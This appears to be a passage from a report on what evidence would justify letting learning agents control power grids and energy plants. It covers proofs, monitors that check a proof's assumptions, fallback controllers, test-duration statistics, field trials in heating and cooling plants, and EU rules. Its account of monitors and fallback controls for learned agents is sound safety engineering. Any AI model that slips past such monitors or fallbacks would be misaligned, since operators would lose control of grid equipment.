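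Ammann expects that AI will let people produce proofs with much less time and effort, and that they will then have to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully. This is right, and it limits what easier proofs can do about unforeseen events, because even a flawless proof that assumes X = 0.5 gives no protection on a grid where X is 0.2.

### Jin's case for systems that adapt

Jin and Lee (2025) argue in *Position* that a guarantee made at design time does not last because the environment changes, the model was incomplete from the start, and a system that never meets new challenges can lose its ability to cope with them. They want systems to be antifragile, Nassim Taleb's term for things that improve when exposed to shocks.

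Their mathematical argument compares the policy that looks best in the agent's model with the one that is really best. The real loss from choosing the wrong one is at least

c − (δ + ε)

where c is how much the model overrates the chosen policy, δ is how much better that policy looks than the best one, and ε is how far the model misjudges the best one. Suppose the chosen policy looks worth 100 but is really worth 40, because it risks a blackout that the model leaves out. The best policy looks worth 95 and is really worth 93. The loss is 93 − 40 = 53, which equals 60 − (5 + 2).

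Jin and Lee prove that in any environment with at least three states and two time steps, someone could construct a distorted model that leads to a catastrophic policy. This doesn't show that the model of a particular grid is distorted in that way, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex systems. Their practical advice doesn't depend on that conclusion. They recommend exposing systems to rare events under controlled conditions, in simulation or on a small scale, and continuing to do so after deployment. They also recommend keeping conventional safeguards as a backup while the system learns.

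*Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) formally defines an agent as antifragile if its dynamic regret is a strictly concave function of how much the environment varies, so that each further increase in variability adds less regret. Dynamic regret is the reward an agent loses compared with making the best decision at every moment. If regret is 10√v, where v is the variability, an agent that spends half its time at v = 1 and half at v = 9 has an average regret of 20, compared with 22.4 at a constant v = 5. The agent therefore benefits from alternating calm and turbulence. But this definition is considerably weaker than requiring an agent to improve because of shocks, since regret still rises with v and an agent can qualify while losing more in every larger shock.

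The evidence so far covers parts of the idea. Jin's slides *Robustness → Antifragility* present a method that trains a policy on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly and safely to a new one. One application is restoring power to critical consumers. Another method detected about 85 percent of new kinds of attack in data from industrial control systems, but the slides give no false-alarm rate.

Adaptation would help with the extra line. After a near miss, the system could change X in its safety model from 0.5 to 0.2. It would correctly predict that −0.40 brings the voltage to 1.00, and allow it. But the update comes too late for the first event, and it creates a new risk. If operators later disconnect the extra line, the updated model will still predict 1.00, but the real voltage will fall to 0.88. Each update needs its own check because learning can introduce errors that a fixed safety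 layer would not have.

### An agenda for combining them

In a research agenda from October 2026, Zheng and colleagues try to connect proofs made before deployment with evidence gathered afterwards. They write mainly about vehicles, drones and robots that use large general-purpose neural networks, and report no experiments of their own. They accept that architecture, testing and proof together do not fully cover events that nobody anticipated, and propose a Simplex system to handle them.

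Their most useful suggestion for power grids is to monitor the assumptions behind a proof instead of looking for anything unusual. On the one-bus grid, the monitor would estimate X after every action and compare it with 0.5. As confidence in an assumption falls, the system would first tighten its limits, then block individual actions, and finally hand over to the safe controller. This gradual response would help after the loss of a line, when large actions are dangerous, but not with the extra line, because tighter limits would block the large action that the grid needs.

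The agenda names four open problems:

- turning informal requirements into precise ones that a program can check
- ensuring that the symbols a program reasons about match the physical world
- combining proofs, test results and measurements into a claim about the whole system
- keeping that claim up to date as the system and its surroundings change

Zheng and colleagues propose a continuously updated record that links each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. When an assumption fails, engineers could use the record to see which claims no longer hold.

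A monitor can't check every assumption, because some depend on things it can't observe while the system is running. For example, voltage measurements didn't reveal the wrong protection settings at Spanish power plants until a plant disconnected.

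## What evidence would justify letting a learning agent act?

Most learned policies have no proof whose assumptions a monitor could check, so operators who want a learning agent to act, and regulators who have to permit it, need another kind of evidence. The obvious candidate is a long record of operation without failures. A short calculation shows how long that record must be.

### How long a test must last

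Suppose an agent fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of every other hour. The chance that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a run so long that an agent with rate p would survive it at most 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

The agent must run for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure to support a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours. If it fails once during the test, the test must last about 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

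That target is not especially strict. IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on control equipment working correctly), defines four levels of reliability. For equipment in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million. Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016) and found that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for about 12 years without a fatal crash to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers.

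A hundred substations running the same agent at once would collect 300,000 hours in about four months. But the formula assumes independent trials, and a heat wave or a software bug would affect all hundred together. Hours of normal operation are also weak evidence of how an agent handles emergencies, so it is often better to count faults instead of hours. On a grid with 2,000 faults a year, showing that an agent mishandles fewer than one in 20,000 takes 60,000 faults, or 30 years.

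Designed equipment has an advantage in accumulating operating hours. Ten thousand relays with the same fixed rule accumulate 300,000 hours in 30 hours, and because nobody changes the rule, the record keeps growing for decades.

### Simulated hours and a real heating network

At one step every five minutes, 300,000 hours are 3.6 million steps. A simulator that calculates 20 steps a second gets through them in 50 hours. The difficulty is that the real failure rate has two parts:

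real rate = rate from events the simulator reproduces correctly + rate from everything else

Simulation can bound only the first part. Suppose that once every ten years the grid meets an event that the simulator lacks, and the agent always fails when it does. That alone is one failure in 87,600 hours, which misses the target, and a million simulated years wouldn't reveal it.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a field test at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. A learned policy ran a heating network with two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and a heat store, making a decision every three minutes. If the temperature in a buffer tank left its permitted range, 45 to 85 °C during production, the factory's ordinary rule-based controller took over until the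 temperature was back in range.

The researchers had trained the policy in a simulator calibrated with data from the plant. Over a two-day check, the simulator's totals for electricity and gas were within about 6 percent of the measured ones. The results were as follows:

| | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned policy | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network, 3 days: learned policy |
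|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| Average run of the heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The learned policy saved 18 percent in simulation but cost almost 4 percent more on the real network. The cost difference is weak evidence, because each controller ran for only three days and the tanks started at different temperatures. The policy's temperature shortfall, three times as large as that of the rules, is harder to dismiss. The policy kept the network stable, but partly by constantly switching the heat store between charging and discharging, and it never used the second heat and power unit. Lademann and colleagues expect that such unfamiliar behavior could make operators reluctant to accept an agent.

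The simulator's energy totals were fairly accurate, but it mispredicted how this policy would perform. Engineers should therefore check the simulator against real runs of the policy, not only against records of the old controller, before counting simulated hours as evidence.

Three days is also very little time. Even if nothing had gone wrong, the formula would show only that the agent fails less often than about once a day.

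Another limit of the calculation, even with real hours, is that it assumes the future resembles the test. A 34-year test that ended in 2026 would have begun in 1992, when neither wind farms nor data centres were large enough to disrupt a regional grid. It would have provided little evidence about what happens when several thousand megawatts of data centres switch to backup power.

### Cooling plants with a new policy every day

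The longest well-documented field tests took place in two commercial cooling plants, where DeepMind and Google tested a learned controller with Trane, a maker of building-control systems (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

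Each test lasted three months, with the learned controller and Trane's rules running on alternate days. Trane had tuned its rules for the tests, which made the comparison fair. The researchers discarded the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy on the campus and 13 percent less in the other building.

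Several designed safeguards protected the plants. The building's control system checked each of the controller's actions, could change it before it reached the equipment, and could switch back to its own rules. The controller also had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 limits on measurements such as water temperatures. It could always meet the action limits, but meeting the measurement limits depended on how accurate its predictions were. It broke the measurement limits about as often as Trane's rules did.

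These results are good evidence that learning can save energy on real equipment, but much weaker evidence that it is safe. Because the learned controller ran only on alternate days, it controlled each plant for at most about 1,080 hours. If it had no serious failure in that time, the formula supports a failure rate below one in 360 hours, or one every 15 days. That might be acceptable in a plant where a mistake lets rooms slowly warm up, but not on a transmission grid. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also counts the tests as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It doesn't count the better-known cooling of Google's own data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used there.

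Even 1,080 hours overstates the evidence for any one version of the controller, because the researchers retrained it every day with the latest data. Each version ran for a day at most, and a day without failures supports only a failure rate below one every eight hours.

Testers can avoid starting again every day by testing the whole routine of retraining and installing the agent, with each version counted as one trial. If about 45 versions all run for their day without failing, the failure rate is probably below about one version in 15. That limit is still loose, and the trials aren't independent, because successive versions share nearly all their training data.

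Freezing the policy would let its record grow, but the plant would keep changing. Luo and colleagues found that temperature sensors drifted and then jumped when technicians recalibrated them, and that dirt gradually made the chillers less efficient. Lademann and colleagues expect new equipment or a new electricity tariff to require changing the simulator and retraining the policy. Engineers have to choose between a policy with an outdated record and a current policy with hardly any record. The choice is easier when a proof still holds after an update, as with Feng and colleagues' monotone voltage policy, because the stability claim doesn't depend on the record.

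### Testing the policy and its fallback separately

A fallback controller can shorten the test. Suppose engineers show that the learned policy proposes a dangerous action less than once in 1,000 hours, and that the fallback fails to prevent harm in fewer than one in 100 takeovers. Together, these claims put the rate of harm below one event in 100,000 hours. The first claim needs 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal, and the second needs 300 successful takeovers, which engineers can trigger deliberately. Testing could take half a year instead of 34 years. Confidence that both claims are true would be at least 90 percent, compared with 95 percent for a single claim.

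This works only if the fallback is as reliable in real emergencies as in the triggered ones. A frozen voltage reading, for instance, could mislead both the policy and the fallback. If a tenth of the dangerous proposals had such a shared cause and the fallback always failed in those cases, the real rate would be about one in 9,200 hours, almost eleven times the target. Engineers should therefore spend most of their effort looking for shared causes, such as a common sensor, grid model or communication link. Unforeseen events are especially likely to be shared causes.

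### Has a learning agent run a power grid?

No published account confirms that an agent trained by deep reinforcement learning has controlled a transmission grid without an operator's approval. The closest case is in the Chinese province of Jiangsu. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a prototype in the provincial grid company's control centre that exchanges data with the centre's main software every five minutes. The prototype takes less than 20 milliseconds to propose settings that keep voltages in range and reduce losses. The evidence for its success comes from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, which show what a proposal should do but don't establish that the agent changed anything by itself.

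In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, a 2024 study with New England's grid operator, Shi, Zhang and colleagues still regarded real-world use as underexplored. This is consistent with the University of Oldenburg group's view that field tests on a real grid are hardly feasible at present.

Most products and projects from 2026 advise people instead of acting themselves. LF Energy (2026), an open-source software foundation, announced a talk for 15 September about a control-room tool that combines reinforcement learning with a conventional grid-analysis program. When the grid loses a component, a learned agent suggests how to reconnect lines and busbars, the analysis program calculates the effect, and the operator sees the result on a map. The agent learned on a benchmark network.

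Emerson, which makes control systems for power and water plants, introduced five "AI agents" in July (Emerson, 2026). Their autonomy is limited to monitoring the plant without being asked. They rank alarms, look for causes and recommend actions, but the operator stays in command. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, a US national laboratory is testing Amazon's tools for similar support during wildfires, hurricanes and attacks.

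A good record as an adviser doesn't show that an agent is ready to act alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, ten of them dangerous, and operators reject nine of the ten. Only one dangerous action is carried out on the grid, but the agent acting alone would have carried out all ten. To use the advisory period as evidence, operators have to record every rejected proposal and work out what it would have done.

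### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Separate EU legislation governs railways.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, narrows the term "safety component". According to a recital, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended solely for performance optimisation or automation.

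This could matter a great deal for hybrids. A provider might present a learned voltage policy as an optimiser and leave safety to a fallback controller. Engineers write all of the fallback's rules, and the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover such software. On this reading, neither half of the hybrid would be high-risk. The opposing argument is that the recital uses the term for systems that could harm people or property, which clearly includes a policy that could black out a city. Until regulators or courts settle the point, providers have a reason to describe their agents as optimisers.

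The amendment also delayed the high-risk duties for critical infrastructure, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes, and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already in service by then generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. How the duties affect an agent that keeps learning therefore depends largely on what counts as a change. The 2024 Act lets providers describe planned changes in advance, and those changes don't trigger a new assessment. A retrained policy can therefore remain the same system in law even though it needs to be tested afresh.

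Operators outside Europe mainly have guidance. Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the United States, Britain and Germany, published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance warns that models drift as production changes, that false alarms distract operators, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It mainly covers machine learning, but the agencies suggest owners can also apply it to rule-based automation.

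| | Status | Proof | Testing | Human oversight | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding for critical infrastructure from 2 December 2027 | Not required | Required, against measures and thresholds set beforehand | Required, including a way to stop the system safely | Named as one way to make a system robust |
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary | Not among its four principles | Continuous testing | Yes | Yes |
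| IEC 61508 (2010 edition) | Standard that contracts and regulators can make binding | Formal proof recommended at the stricter levels | Required | No special rule for AI | Equipment must reach or keep a safe state |

Functional-safety standards are poorly suited to learning agents because they call for engineers to trace each piece of software to a written requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at its three strictest safety levels. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, is more open to AI. It classifies AI by how far existing safety standards can cover it and by whether it makes decisions automatically, and it describes how a conventional controller can supervise an AI component. Because it is a technical report, it imposes no requirements. A companion project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is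 meant to supply them.

None of these texts specifies how many hours of testing are enough for a learning agent on a power grid. IEC 61508 sets permitted failure rates, while the AI Act leaves the thresholds largely to the provider.

### Four stages before wider autonomy

Operators could collect the evidence in stages, and give the agent more freedom only when each stage has produced its part.

1. Offline. The agent runs in simulators and on recorded data. Engineers compare it with a good set of written rules and include kinds of event that they kept out of its training.
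2. Shadow. The agent receives live measurements and makes proposals, but nobody carries them out. Engineers see how it copes with missing or faulty data and how often it would have done something dangerous.
3. Advisory. Operators see the proposals and decide. They record what they reject, and why.
4. Bounded autonomy. The agent acts alone, but only with certain devices, within fixed limits, and where a tested fallback can recover from its mistakes. The limits widen as the record grows.

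The cooling plants show why recorded data aren't enough. Trane's rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a model trained on the old data could predict energy use well even if its predictions didn't depend on its own actions. Such a model would have passed an ordinary accuracy test but controlled the plant badly. Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing the chillers' temperature setting by half a degree Fahrenheit in the model and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what engineers expected. Grid engineers could apply the same test to reactive power and voltage.

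Shadow operation has a similar gap. The grid responds to the operators' actions, so the agent never faces the consequences of its own. If the agent would have switched a line at noon but the operators didn't, its afternoon proposals start from a grid where that line was never switched. Engineers have to simulate what the agent's actions would have caused, which brings the simulator's errors back into the evidence.

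In the advisory stage, operators have to judge proposals they didn't make. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations* (2025), therefore consider explanations a critical requirement. They want to tell operators what would have changed the agent's decision. Mussi and colleagues wrote their position paper for the AI4REALNET project, whose partners include grid and railway companies. The project covers both AI that advises operators and autonomous AI that people supervise.

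The heating network and the cooling plants were at the fourth stage. Both were sensible places to start because heat moves slowly and the old controller could take over at any time. A short feeder with a voltage policy that has been proven stable would be a reasonable next step. The Oldenburg group's doubts about field tests are a strong reason not to begin with a transmission grid, but they don't rule out shadow operation, in which the agent controls nothing.

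After retraining or a major change to the grid, the agent should return at least to the shadow stage. If every update requires 3,000 hours in that stage, an operator can make about two updates a year. This rules out daily learning, which some supporters consider essential for resilience, unless the safety claim rests on a proof or a fallback.

### When there is no time to approve

The usual objection to the advisory stage is that approval takes too long when it matters most. In the Iberian blackout, generators began to fall out of step 22 seconds after the first transformer tripped. An operator who needed one minute to understand a proposal would have approved it after the collapse. Approval can also become a habit. Someone who has seen 999 good proposals is unlikely to examine the next one closely, and may have lost the skills to do so, as CISA and its partners warn.

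The objection is right about emergencies this fast, and operators long ago accepted its conclusion for designed equipment. People approve a relay's rule and settings beforehand, and the relay then disconnects a faulty line without further approval. The AI Act would allow the same for AI, because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy rather than human approval of every action.

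Approving a learned policy beforehand is harder than approving a relay, since nobody can read through all the policy's possible responses. People can instead approve a set of limits, such as which devices the agent may use and how far it may adjust them. The evidence for letting it act within those limits will be scarcest for the fastest emergencies. Showing that an agent fails in less than 1 percent of collapses like the Iberian one would take about 300 such collapses, so nearly all the trials would have to be simulated.

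For now, the case for using learning agents is stronger earlier in such an event. In Spain, about ten minutes passed between the second oscillation and the final rise in voltage. If an agent had recommended connecting idle shunt reactors in that interval, operators would have had enough time to check the advice.
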